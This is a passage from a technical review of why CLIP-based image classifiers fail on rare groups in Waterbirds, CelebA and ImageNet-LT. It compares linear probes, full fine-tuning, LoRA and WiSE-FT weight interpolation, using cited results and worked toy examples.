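The calculation ignores the intercept and the class imbalance. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so an intercept would push the first step towards "landbird". A component that all embeddings share has the same effect. If its length is m, the bracket for waterbirds on land becomes c² − 0.90b² − 0.54m², and the bracket for landbirds on water gains 0.54m². Waterbirds on land would then be misclassified even at smaller values of b.

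The probes that Zaazou and Thomas trained without counterexamples (r = 1) give a rough indication of whether the background coordinate is larger than the class coordinate. Every training image moves the weights in the direction (c, b), however long training lasts, so the probe gets a minority image right only if c is larger than b. The CLIP probe averaged 62.4% on a test set with four equal groups. Even if it got every majority image right, it must have got about 25% of minority images right, and its worst group scored 24.5%. The background coordinate was therefore larger for roughly three in four minority images.

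The assumption that bird and background embeddings simply add up also has some support. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 composites by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared each composite's embedding with the sum of its object and background embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2 with ViT-B/16, against 0.66 to 0.75 for encoders of the same size trained without text. The paper mentions that embeddings of natural images cluster in a narrow cone, so part of this similarity could be an artefact. If three unrelated images had embeddings with pairwise cosines of 0.77, comparing one embedding with the sum of the other two would also give 0.82.

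Dai and Joshi tested the role of the background more directly. From each Waterbirds image's embedding, they removed the direction of the embedding of the exact background photograph used in that image, then applied their ordinary probe to the result. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.3% to 88.2% with the ViT and from 61.4% to 79.3% with the ResNet. Removing the embeddings of ten random scenes made almost no difference. When they instead erased the backgrounds from the images themselves, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with the ViT and 87.2% with the ResNet. Most of the errors in the worst group therefore come from the background, even for probes that beat the zero-shot classifier.

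### What longer training does

The first training step is a poor guide to where training ends. Once the probe classifies the majority images with a comfortable margin, those images contribute little to the gradient. The minority images still have high loss, so their gradients start to push the background weight back down.

Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With c = 1, b = 2, very small steps and 95% of images in the majority groups, the scores in favour of the right class develop as follows.

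| Training time | Score of majority images | Score of minority images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −1.1 |
| 11 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| 22 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Until time 22 the probe gets every minority image wrong, although its average accuracy is already 95%. After that it gets every image right. Both scores keep growing, and the difference between them settles at ln 19 (about 2.9), the log odds that background and bird match. The background therefore keeps the influence justified by how often it matches the bird in the training data, but the class weight grows without limit and eventually outweighs it.

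This is a case of a general result, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its class. In the two-coordinate model, this vector is (1/c, 0), which ignores the background.

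Real embeddings have many more coordinates, and those can spoil the happy ending. Suppose each of the n minority images in the training set also has a coordinate of size e that no other image shares, such as an unusual branch. The probe can now classify most images by their background and memorise the exceptions. Minimising the length of w shows that the max-margin classifier gets new minority images wrong if

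$$\frac{1}{c^2} > \frac{1}{b^2} + \frac{4n}{e^2}.$$

The left side is the squared length of the weights needed to classify by the bird. The right side is the squared length needed to classify by the background and memorise the n exceptions. The second solution needs smaller weights when the background coordinate is larger or there are fewer exceptions. Longer training doesn't help here, because every training image is already classified correctly.

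It is unclear how closely CLIP fits this second case. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, but ResNet-50 embeddings have only 1,024 coordinates, so the images can't all have private coordinates. The 240 minority images could have nearly private ones.

Holstege and colleagues describe the same preference in terms of variance. Split the embeddings into uncorrelated directions, and let λ_k be the variance along direction k. If v_k is the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one, the squared length that the max-margin classifier minimises is

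$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A linear probe needs only a small weight to use a direction with large variance, so a penalty on the weights affects such directions less. Backgrounds vary a lot between images, so they are likely to lie along these directions. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. The encoder was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, not CLIP, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Holstege and colleagues ran every fit to convergence and tuned its penalty on large weights, so stopping too early can't account for the gain. Whitening needs no group labels and little computation, so it is easy to try on CLIP embeddings.

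### What could have produced 7.9%

In the model, learning rate, number of steps and embedding scale combine into a single quantity. If all embeddings were half as long, each step would change the scores by a quarter as much, and training would need four times as many steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, acts as a higher learning rate. The usual setting of 0.9 multiplies the rate by about ten.

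Zhang and Ré trained on Waterbirds for at most 100 epochs in batches of 128, or about 3,800 steps. With their learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9, the training time as defined in the table is 38. That would be long enough in the example above, where the probe starts to classify minority images correctly at time 22. If the embeddings were half as long, this would take until about time 86, and the probe would still get every minority image wrong when training stopped. They didn't scale the embeddings to length one before feeding them to the probe, and they don't report the lengths. With ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 trained under the same settings, training could easily have been long enough for one probe but too short for the other, which would explain why one collapsed while the other gained 40 points.

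Several details fit undertraining. The learning rate of 0.001 was the highest of the three they tried, and they list it for every dataset, which suggests that a higher one might have done better. The failed probe's average accuracy was only 93.5%, compared with 96.6% for the ResNet probe of Dai and Joshi. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% and score 0% on the worst group, so an average of 93.5% with a worst group at 7.9% suggests that the probe had barely begun to use the bird. Overtraining is an unlikely explanation, because they kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy and would have kept an earlier version of the probe if it had done better.

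The number of epochs alone is evidence against undertraining. Dai and Joshi trained for one epoch, which would be only 38 steps at the same batch size, and got much better results. If undertraining is the explanation, they must have used a much higher learning rate, smaller batches, longer embeddings or an optimiser that takes larger steps. Their main text gives none of these settings. The starting point could also matter, since a probe that starts from the zero-shot weights can already classify birds to some extent.

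Regularisation is unlikely to explain the 7.9%. At the listed strength of 0.00005, weight decay would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.2% over training. A much stronger penalty could do harm, because very strong regularisation has the same effect as very short training. As the penalty grows, the best weights become tiny and point in the same direction as the first gradient step, (c, 0.90b).

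Undertraining is the best available explanation, but it remains untested because none of these papers varies the learning rate, the number of steps and the embedding scale one at a time for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. One could test it by training the same probe ten times longer, and training it again on rescaled embeddings. This would take little compute, since the embeddings need to be computed only once.

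### Why the CelebA result is more stable

Undertraining is a poor explanation for CelebA. The dataset is so large that 50 epochs take about 63,600 steps, 17 times as many as on Waterbirds. Average accuracy also leaves little room for improvement. Both of Zhang and Ré's probes reach 94.7%, while Dai and Joshi's reach 95.3% and 94.8%.

The first gradient step also differs here. If y is hair colour (blond or not) and a is sex (female or male), the average of ya is only 0.10. Sex could mislead the first step by itself only if its coordinate were more than three times the size of the hair coordinate. Class imbalance has a much stronger effect. Because 85% of the training images show people who are not blond, any shared component of the embeddings pushes the probe towards "not blond" from the start.

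Longer training corrects this only to the extent that the images make the label clear. A bird is either a waterbird or a landbird, and a good embedding can make that nearly certain, so evidence from the bird can outweigh odds of 62 to 1 from the background. But hair colour comes in shades, and the people who labelled the portraits had to choose a cutoff. For a man with light brown or dark blond hair, the odds of 48 to 1 against a "blond" label still determine the prediction after training has converged, so more steps or a better optimiser would only bring the probe closer to predicting "not blond".

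The zero-shot classifier hasn't learned how rare blond hair is in the dataset. In Zhang and Ré's version, it labels too many people blond, which lowers its average accuracy but helps it classify blond men correctly. Training raised average accuracy by 13 points with ResNet-50 and 23 with ViT-L/14, largely because the classifier learned that blond hair is rare. This also lowered worst-group accuracy, because the classifier became less likely to label blond men as blond.

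An experiment by Dai and Joshi suggests that a good part of the problem is the threshold. They removed the embedding of a bald celebrity of the same sex from each portrait's embedding, hoping to leave only the hair. Worst-group accuracy with the ResNet rose from 38.9% to 83.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 87.8%. But removing the embedding of a Waterbirds photograph, which has nothing to do with hair or sex, also raised worst-group accuracy, to 55.6%, and removing that of a meaningless string of letters and digits raised it to 50.6%. These removals probably helped because all CLIP embeddings share a component, and removing some of it weakens the push towards "not blond".

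The rest of the gain required pictures of people, and matching the sex mattered, since pictures of bald celebrities of the opposite sex brought the ResNet to only 66.1%. The embeddings allow much better results, as Dai and Joshi reached about 90% with linear classifiers trained on group-balanced data.

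## Full fine-tuning of the image encoder

Full fine-tuning can add information that CLIP's embeddings lack, but it can also damage what the encoder learned in pretraining. There is good evidence that it often lowers accuracy on new kinds of images, but much less is known about its effect on rare groups within the fine-tuning data.

### How a random head distorts the encoder

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the losses on new images to the way training starts. Fine-tuning usually puts a new linear classifier (the head) with random weights on top of the encoder, then trains both together. In their simplified model the encoder is a matrix B, the head is a vector v, and the output for an input x is vᵀBx. If training minimises the squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

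$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top .$$

Each training image contributes its error multiplied by the head to the encoder's update. A random head makes large errors, so the encoder gets large updates that mostly compensate for the bad head. Each contribution also points along a training input x_i, so if no training image varies in some direction, the encoder's response to that direction does not change.

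A toy example similar to theirs, but with specific numbers, shows why this does harm. Suppose each image has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the head multiplies it by v, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder is already ideal, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so training only needs to set v to 1. All training images have x₂ = 0.

A linear probe trains only v and reaches v = 1. Full fine-tuning trains v and b₁ together and stops once v·b₁ = 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant during fine-tuning, which determines the final values of v and b₁.

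| Training | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Final v | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 | 1 | 2.85 |
| Fine-tuning from the probe (v = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models are right on the training images, but the two that started from a bad head are wrong on images that vary along x₂, because fine-tuning changed b₁ to fit the head and left b₂ as it was. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that in linear networks with good enough pretrained features, fine-tuning does worse than a probe on data that varies along directions missing from the training data. This holds at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

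### Probing first, then fine-tuning

The last row of the table shows their remedy, which is to fit a linear probe and then fine-tune the whole model starting from that probe. The head starts out nearly right, so the encoder needs to change very little. They tested this on ten datasets that differed from the training data, such as real photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Accuracy | Familiar data, 6 datasets | New data, 10 datasets | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 | Four variants of ImageNet, same model |
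|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 48.1% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 58.1% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 81.7% | about 60.6% |

The first two columns average CLIP with other kinds of pretraining, while the last two cover CLIP alone. How fine-tuned CLIP compares with the linear probe depends on how unfamiliar the images are. On ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, the fine-tuned model was more accurate, at 71.5% versus 69.7% for the probe. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks and other renditions, it was less accurate, at 52.4% versus 70.6%.

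The result also depends on pretraining quality. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained encoder on Living-17, fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on new data, compared with 66% for the probe. Early stopping helped fine-tuning little, as the theory predicts. Even when they used the new data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

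Their check of the mechanism is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but those of unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far. So features in a real network move for all images, not only for training data as in the linear model. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning cut both movements to about 0.001 and raised accuracy, which is better support for the mechanism.

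CLIP's zero-shot class embeddings can serve as the initial classification head, so a random one isn't needed. Kumar and colleagues suggest this, and Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from that starting point. Later methods improve on linear probing before fine-tuning in other ways, sometimes only slightly. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), which keeps CLIP's image-text loss during fine-tuning, reached 41.3% on unfamiliar satellite images, compared with 40.4% for probing first.

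### New data and rare groups

These experiments measure accuracy on images unlike any in the training set. In Waterbirds, all four combinations of bird and background occur in training, though some are rare. A waterbird in a forest combines a familiar kind of bird with a familiar kind of background, so the argument about directions that no training image contains doesn't apply directly to worst-group accuracy. It would apply if the training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

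Kumar and colleagues trained on some kinds of bear in Living-17 and tested on others, so their result (77.8% for fine-tuning, 82.2% for a probe) measures accuracy on new data. Zhang and Ré's version of the dataset includes some images of every kind in training, so it measures accuracy on rare groups instead.

Training a linear probe before fine-tuning may also not help rare groups. The probe provides a head that already fits most training images, but on CelebA it does so partly by rarely classifying men as blond. Fine-tuning from this head avoids the damage a random head would do to the encoder, but it starts with the probe's bias.

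The benchmark version of FMoW, a collection of satellite images in 62 land-use categories, reports accuracy for the worst region of the world on images taken later than the training images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that fine-tuning pretrained models on FMoW improved accuracy on the earlier and later images together, both on average and in the worst region. Linear probes on CLIP followed the same trend. These results give no sign that fine-tuning lowers accuracy in the worst region, but the fine-tuned models were not CLIP.

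*StarFT* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with an added loss meant to discourage reliance on spurious attributes, then tested the model zero-shot on Waterbirds. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 61.2 points to 49.9, so fine-tuning on unrelated images need not increase reliance on backgrounds.

### Rare classes on ImageNet-LT

*Exploring Vision-Language Models for Imbalanced Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports results for CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on three datasets in which some classes have many training images and others very few. ImageNet-LT and Places-LT are versions of ImageNet and the Places scene dataset with most images removed from some classes, and iNaturalist 2018 covers 8,142 species. In the table, common classes have more than 100 training images and rare classes have fewer than 20. The test sets have the same number of images for every class.

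| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | common | 82.0% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-LT | rare | 69.6% | 39.9% | 19.0% |
| Places-LT | common | 40.9% | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| Places-LT | rare | 44.6% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| iNaturalist | common | 9.9% | 79.4% | 62.4% |
| iNaturalist | rare | 4.6% | 59.1% | 0.1% |

Full fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT by 30 points from its zero-shot level, and the linear probe lowered it by 51. The probe also caused the larger drop on Places-LT. On iNaturalist, zero-shot CLIP recognises hardly any species, so its accuracy could not fall much.

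One of the zero-shot figures for ImageNet-LT must be wrong. The scores of the trained classifiers imply that 38.5% of classes are common and 13.6% are rare. With those shares, the zero-shot accuracies for common, medium and rare classes would average 74.8%, but the paper gives 70.5%. The 82.0% for common classes is probably the error. Zero-shot accuracy should be similar for all three groups, because removing training photographs can't affect a classifier that never uses them. The rare-class figure of 69.6% is close to the overall 70.5%, so the drop on rare classes still holds.

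The probe's 19.0% is harder to interpret, because short training may have lowered it. With nearly the same settings, a probe on CLIP's ResNet-101 reached only 9.3% overall, compared with 53.6% zero-shot, and got no rare class right. A probe that had finished training would not do so badly. On iNaturalist, too, the frozen encoder had information that the probe failed to use, since accuracy on rare species rose to 59.3%, as high as with full fine-tuning, when Wang and colleagues put a small transformer on top of the frozen ViT-L/14 encoder.

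A classifier trained on such data also learns to predict rare classes less often, which lowers its accuracy on those classes in a balanced test set even if the features are perfect. Balanced softmax corrects for this by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training, so the classifier doesn't have to learn the frequencies. With the small transformer on the frozen encoder, balanced softmax raised rare-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 49.1% to 70.4%, slightly above zero-shot. With full fine-tuning of ResNet-101, rare-class accuracy rose from 26.7% to 43.6%, still 9 points below zero-shot.

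*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) and its successor, *LIFT+* (2025), also found that full fine-tuning lowers rare-class accuracy even when the loss corrects for class frequency. They attribute the remaining damage to the encoder, which can fit a few training images so closely that new images of the same class end up elsewhere in the embedding space. Correcting for frequency cannot undo this. The problem resembles feature distortion, but the new images come from classes seen in training.

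### Why a rare class differs from a rare group

A rare group shares its label with a larger group. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but 1,113 of waterbirds, which is plenty to learn what a waterbird looks like. A class with fewer than 20 images has no such help. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two problems by splitting the probability of a class into three factors:

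$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

Here x_core is the part of the image that shows the class, such as the bird, and a is the attribute, such as the background. A rare class has a small P(y). A spurious correlation changes the middle factor, which is small for waterbirds on land even if both kinds of bird are equally common. The ImageNet-LT results are therefore weak evidence about Waterbirds. They are more relevant to CelebA, where blond men are a rare group within the rarer class.

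*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of balancing the classes without group labels when fully fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet. One method discards images from the larger class until both classes are the same size. This helps on CelebA because it removes only people who aren't blond, which raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. It lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it would cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

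The alternative to discarding images is to keep them all and show those of the smaller class more often. On CelebA, this made worst-group accuracy collapse during training. LaBonte and colleagues think the network memorised the few blond men because it saw them so often. They trained about three times longer than usual, and well-timed early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. Combining the two approaches did best on Waterbirds, with 81.1%, while discarding images did best on CelebA, with 74.1%. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. A single score for "full fine-tuning" can therefore reflect the training length and sampling as much as the decision to train the encoder.

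### Direct measurements of CLIP

Few papers directly measure the worst-group accuracy of fully fine-tuned CLIP. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained a network by ERM on Waterbirds, starting from OpenAI's CLIP weights, and got a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% or 26.5%, depending on whether group information was available. ERM ignores groups, so the difference presumably comes from how they chose among training runs. Both scores are within the range of published zero-shot results and below nearly all the linear probes in the previous section, most of which scored between 57% and 72%.

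That suggests that full fine-tuning is worse than a probe for rare groups, but it is one experiment, and the probe results come from other papers with different training setups. Fully fine-tuned networks without CLIP pretraining often do much better on Waterbirds. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) lists a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained by ERM, and *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports 89.3% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Training the whole encoder therefore doesn't always lead to low worst-group accuracy. CLIP's low score could be due to its pretraining or an unsuitable learning rate, and this comparison can't distinguish between them.

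Phan and colleagues list a ResNet-50 that scored 45.0% on CelebA, close to the 38.9% and 47.2% of Dai and Joshi's CLIP probes. Training the encoder evidently doesn't remove the bias against calling men blond. The same paper has a row called "Fine-tuned CLIP", but it doesn't measure full fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, the row lists 786,432 trained parameters, exactly the size of the final projection layer, so the rest of the encoder stayed frozen.

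*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) measured how much encoder training improves the features by fitting a new last layer to each encoder on group-balanced data. On CelebA, the best encoder trained on the dataset reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy, and one not trained on it reached 88.3%. For many of the networks, sex became harder to predict from the features as training on hair colour continued. These results are not specific to CLIP, but they suggest that much of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning on CelebA arises in the final classifier.

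### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to change the encoder. It keeps each original weight matrix θ₀ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices,

$$\theta = \theta_0 + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

The rank r is small. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. The encoder could still learn a spurious correlation with so few parameters, because a background cue may need only one direction in the embedding, and even a rank-1 correction can strengthen one direction.

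*FairLoRA* (Sukumaran et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on CLIP ViT-B/32 and two other encoders. The datasets were aircraft photographs, Waterbirds, and GeoDE, which contains images of objects from six regions of the world. The paper found that LoRA didn't systematically disadvantage any group, even at the lowest ranks, although overall performance often dropped at ranks below 4. Its measures include the lowest F1 score of any group (which combines false alarms and misses) and the variance of the loss between groups, so the result isn't directly comparable with the worst-group accuracies above.

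*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion for demographic groups, using encoders other than CLIP. In classifying people's ages from photographs, LoRA had lower worst-group accuracy than full fine-tuning with ViT-Base. The difference disappeared with the larger Swin-v2-Large.

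## Interpolating between zero-shot and trained weights

On CelebA, the zero-shot classifier labels too many people blond, while the trained probe labels very few men blond. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the two, giving an intermediate classifier that might do reasonably well on both groups and requires no training beyond the probe. In Zhang and Ré's experiments, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA well above that of either classifier but did not improve it on Waterbirds.

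### Averaging weights and averaging scores

Wortsman and colleagues mix the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ₁ as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, so α = 0 gives the zero-shot classifier and α = 1 gives the trained one.

If the encoder is frozen, the two classifiers differ only in their final matrices, W₀ and W₁. For an image with embedding u, the averaged classifier computes

$$\left[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\right]^\top u = (1-\alpha)\,W_0^\top u + \alpha\,W_1^\top u .$$

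The right side is the same weighted average, taken over the two classifiers' scores. For a linear probe, then, averaging weights and averaging scores are the same thing. (These are the scores before the softmax. Averaging the probabilities would give a different classifier.)

With two classes, all that matters is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. A positive margin means a correct answer. Margins average in the same way as scores, so it's easy to work out what happens to a single image. Take two invented portraits from a task like CelebA:

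| Portrait | Zero-shot margin | Probe margin | Margin of the mixture | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | +0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 − 1.4α | α < 0.29 |
| Woman who isn't blond | −0.3 | +2.0 | −0.3 + 2.3α | α > 0.13 |

Each classifier gets one portrait wrong. At α = 0.2 the margins are +0.12 and +0.16, so the mixture gets both right.

Now suppose the zero-shot classifier also gets the blond man wrong, with a margin of −0.2. The mixture's margin is −0.2 − 0.8α, which is negative for every α between 0 and 1. The same holds for any image that both classifiers get wrong, because an average of two negative numbers is negative. If such images make up most of a group, no value of α can give that group good accuracy.

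Interpolation can also fail when every image has one classifier that gets it right. Say the zero-shot classifier gets a minority image right by a margin of a and a majority image wrong by b, while the probe gets the first wrong by c and the second right by d. The mixture gets both right if

$$\frac{b}{b+d} < \alpha < \frac{a}{a+c},$$

and such an α exists only if bc < ad. If the probe's margin for the blond man were −3.0 instead of −1.0, he would need α below 0.12 and the woman would still need it above 0.13.

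Multiplying all of the probe's scores by five doesn't affect whether a good α exists, because it multiplies both sides of bc < ad by five. But it moves the range of good values, in this example from 0.13–0.29 to 0.03–0.07. A search that tries only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would find a good value in the first range but not in the second.

### Gains on CelebA but not on Waterbirds

Zhang and Ré applied WiSE-FT to their linear probes, with these results:

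| Dataset and encoder | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, probe | Worst group, WiSE-FT | Average, WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 11.9% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 28.3% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 49.8% (appendix) | 7.9% | 49.8% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 97.6% |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.8% |
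| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

On CelebA, the mixture beat the better of the two classifiers by 12 points with ResNet-50 and 18 with ViT-L/14, even though the probes were very poor on the worst group. This is less surprising given that the probes and the zero-shot classifiers have different worst groups. The probes do worst on blond men. The zero-shot classifiers must do worst on another group, because the test set contains 180 blond men and no whole number out of 180 gives either of their worst-group accuracies, 74.0% or 62.1%. Their worst group is probably one of the two non-blond groups, since the ResNet-50 version labels at least one in six non-blond people as blond.

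Raising α from zero therefore improves accuracy on non-blond people and lowers it on blond men. Worst-group accuracy should peak roughly where these two accuracies are equal. With ResNet-50, the mixture's worst-group accuracy is only 3.0 points below its average accuracy, as one would expect near that point.

CelebA may not need interpolation. If the zero-shot classifier's main fault is that it predicts "blond" too often, then subtracting a constant from its blond score might fix much of the problem without a probe. One could choose the constant using the same validation images that Zhang and Ré used to choose α. They didn't include this baseline, so their results can't separate the effect of what the probe learned about hair from the effect of a change in threshold.

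The comparison with text-only methods is also closer than it looks in the table. Without any training images, the corrected prompts of Chuang and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 82.2% with ResNet-50 and 76.1% with ViT-L/14. Interpolation did 3 to 4 points better, but it required a probe trained on the full training set, and its average accuracy was 6 to 7 points lower than the probe's.

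On Waterbirds, WiSE-FT with either encoder scores the same as one of the two classifiers it interpolates between. With ResNet-50, it matches the zero-shot classifier reported in the appendix. Zhang and Ré plotted worst-group against average accuracy, and no mixture beat that classifier on Waterbirds or the probe on Living-17. The plot doesn't cover ViT-L/14, but that encoder's WiSE-FT scores on Waterbirds match the probe's in both average and worst-group accuracy, so the search over α probably ended at 1 (the probe alone).

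However, the ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds is weak evidence against interpolation. The 7.9% probe is an outlier that probably had too little training, and mixing a decent classifier with a broken one is unlikely to help. A mixture with a probe like Dai and Joshi's, which scored 61.4%, could turn out differently. The search over α, in steps of 0.1, may also have been too coarse. The probe used embeddings at their original length, while the zero-shot rule scales them to length one and divides by the temperature. The two sets of scores could easily differ in scale by a large factor, which would confine the useful values of α to a narrow range near one end.

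A simpler explanation for ViT-L/14 is that the zero-shot classifier and the trained probe may have the same worst group. Yang and colleagues found that a closely related zero-shot model does worst on waterbirds on land, where one would also expect a trained probe to do worst. If so, the probe is 40 points better on that group, and moving back towards the zero-shot weights mostly lowers worst-group accuracy. The same probably applies to Living-17, where zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 6.0% or less.

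Interpolation can evidently help for reasons unrelated to spurious attributes. CIFAR-10.02 has no spurious attribute, but interpolation still gained 7 points on it with ResNet-50. On the similar CIFAR-10.001, interpolation raised the probe's worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 53.3%.

### Do the two classifiers rely on different cues?

Wortsman and colleagues explain the gains by noting that the two classifiers make different mistakes and that each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. When the two disagreed, the average more often matched the trained classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the zero-shot classifier on most of the unfamiliar variants of ImageNet, such as sketches.

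Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the average was also right about many images that both models got wrong, which the explanation above doesn't cover. They illustrate how this can happen with an image of a brown dog on grass, which the models must classify as a dog, cow or camel. One model relies on the animal's shape and the background, and scores the classes 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it answers "cow". The other relies on shape and fur, and scores them 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it answers "camel". The average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined answer is "dog". Both models give "dog" the same score based on its shape, but the background and fur mislead them toward different classes, so averaging halves each wrong score.

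Their theory generalises this. Each model uses some features that always indicate the class and some spurious ones. In new data, each spurious feature has a probability p of losing its connection with the class and pointing to a random one instead. A model fails when too many of its spurious features point to the same wrong class. Averaging two models that use different spurious features makes this less likely. In a simulation with p = 0.9, two models that each used two reliable and three spurious features were each 86.6% accurate, and their average was 97.4% accurate. When the models shared one feature of each kind, the average was only about 94% accurate.

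Lin and colleagues then trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. The colour of every patch revealed the digit in training, but in testing each patch had a probability p of taking a random colour. At p = 0.7, two networks trained from different random starting points scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, so that there was only one spurious feature, both networks and their average scored about 37%, and averaging 16 networks didn't help either.

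Waterbirds resembles the second experiment because it has one dominant spurious attribute, the background. The ResNet-50 zero-shot classifier already relies heavily on the background, and training on Waterbirds encourages more reliance on it. The theory predicts little gain from averaging in this case, and there was none. The ViT-L/14 and Living-17 results are also consistent with the theory, because an average can do worse than the better model if the other is much weaker.

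The older explanation, that the classifiers make different mistakes, fits CelebA better than the idea that they use different spurious features. The dog example needs at least three classes, and CelebA has two. With two classes, a weighted average of scores can't correct an image that both classifiers get wrong, so the whole gain on CelebA must come from images that one of them already got right. The likely reason is that one classifier predicts "blond" too often and the other too rarely, which can happen even if both use the same spurious features.

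Another, more basic reason not to expect too much from this theory for rare groups is that it concerns how often a model fails when spurious features break down at random. Lin and colleagues contrast this with worst-case analysis, in which an averaged model can still fail because it uses spurious features. Worst-group accuracy is closer to the worst case, because the background is misleading in every image of a waterbird on land.

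### Interpolating a whole encoder

After full fine-tuning, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the scores, because an encoder's output isn't linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives a network that does no better than chance. But fine-tuning CLIP starts from the zero-shot weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. They fine-tuned the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and five variants.

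| | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Linear probe, α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Interpolation helped the fully fine-tuned model more than the probe. It recovered all the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost on the variants and added another 3.5 points. ImageNet accuracy also rose slightly. These results are averages over new kinds of images, though, so they are weak evidence about accuracy on rare groups in the training data.

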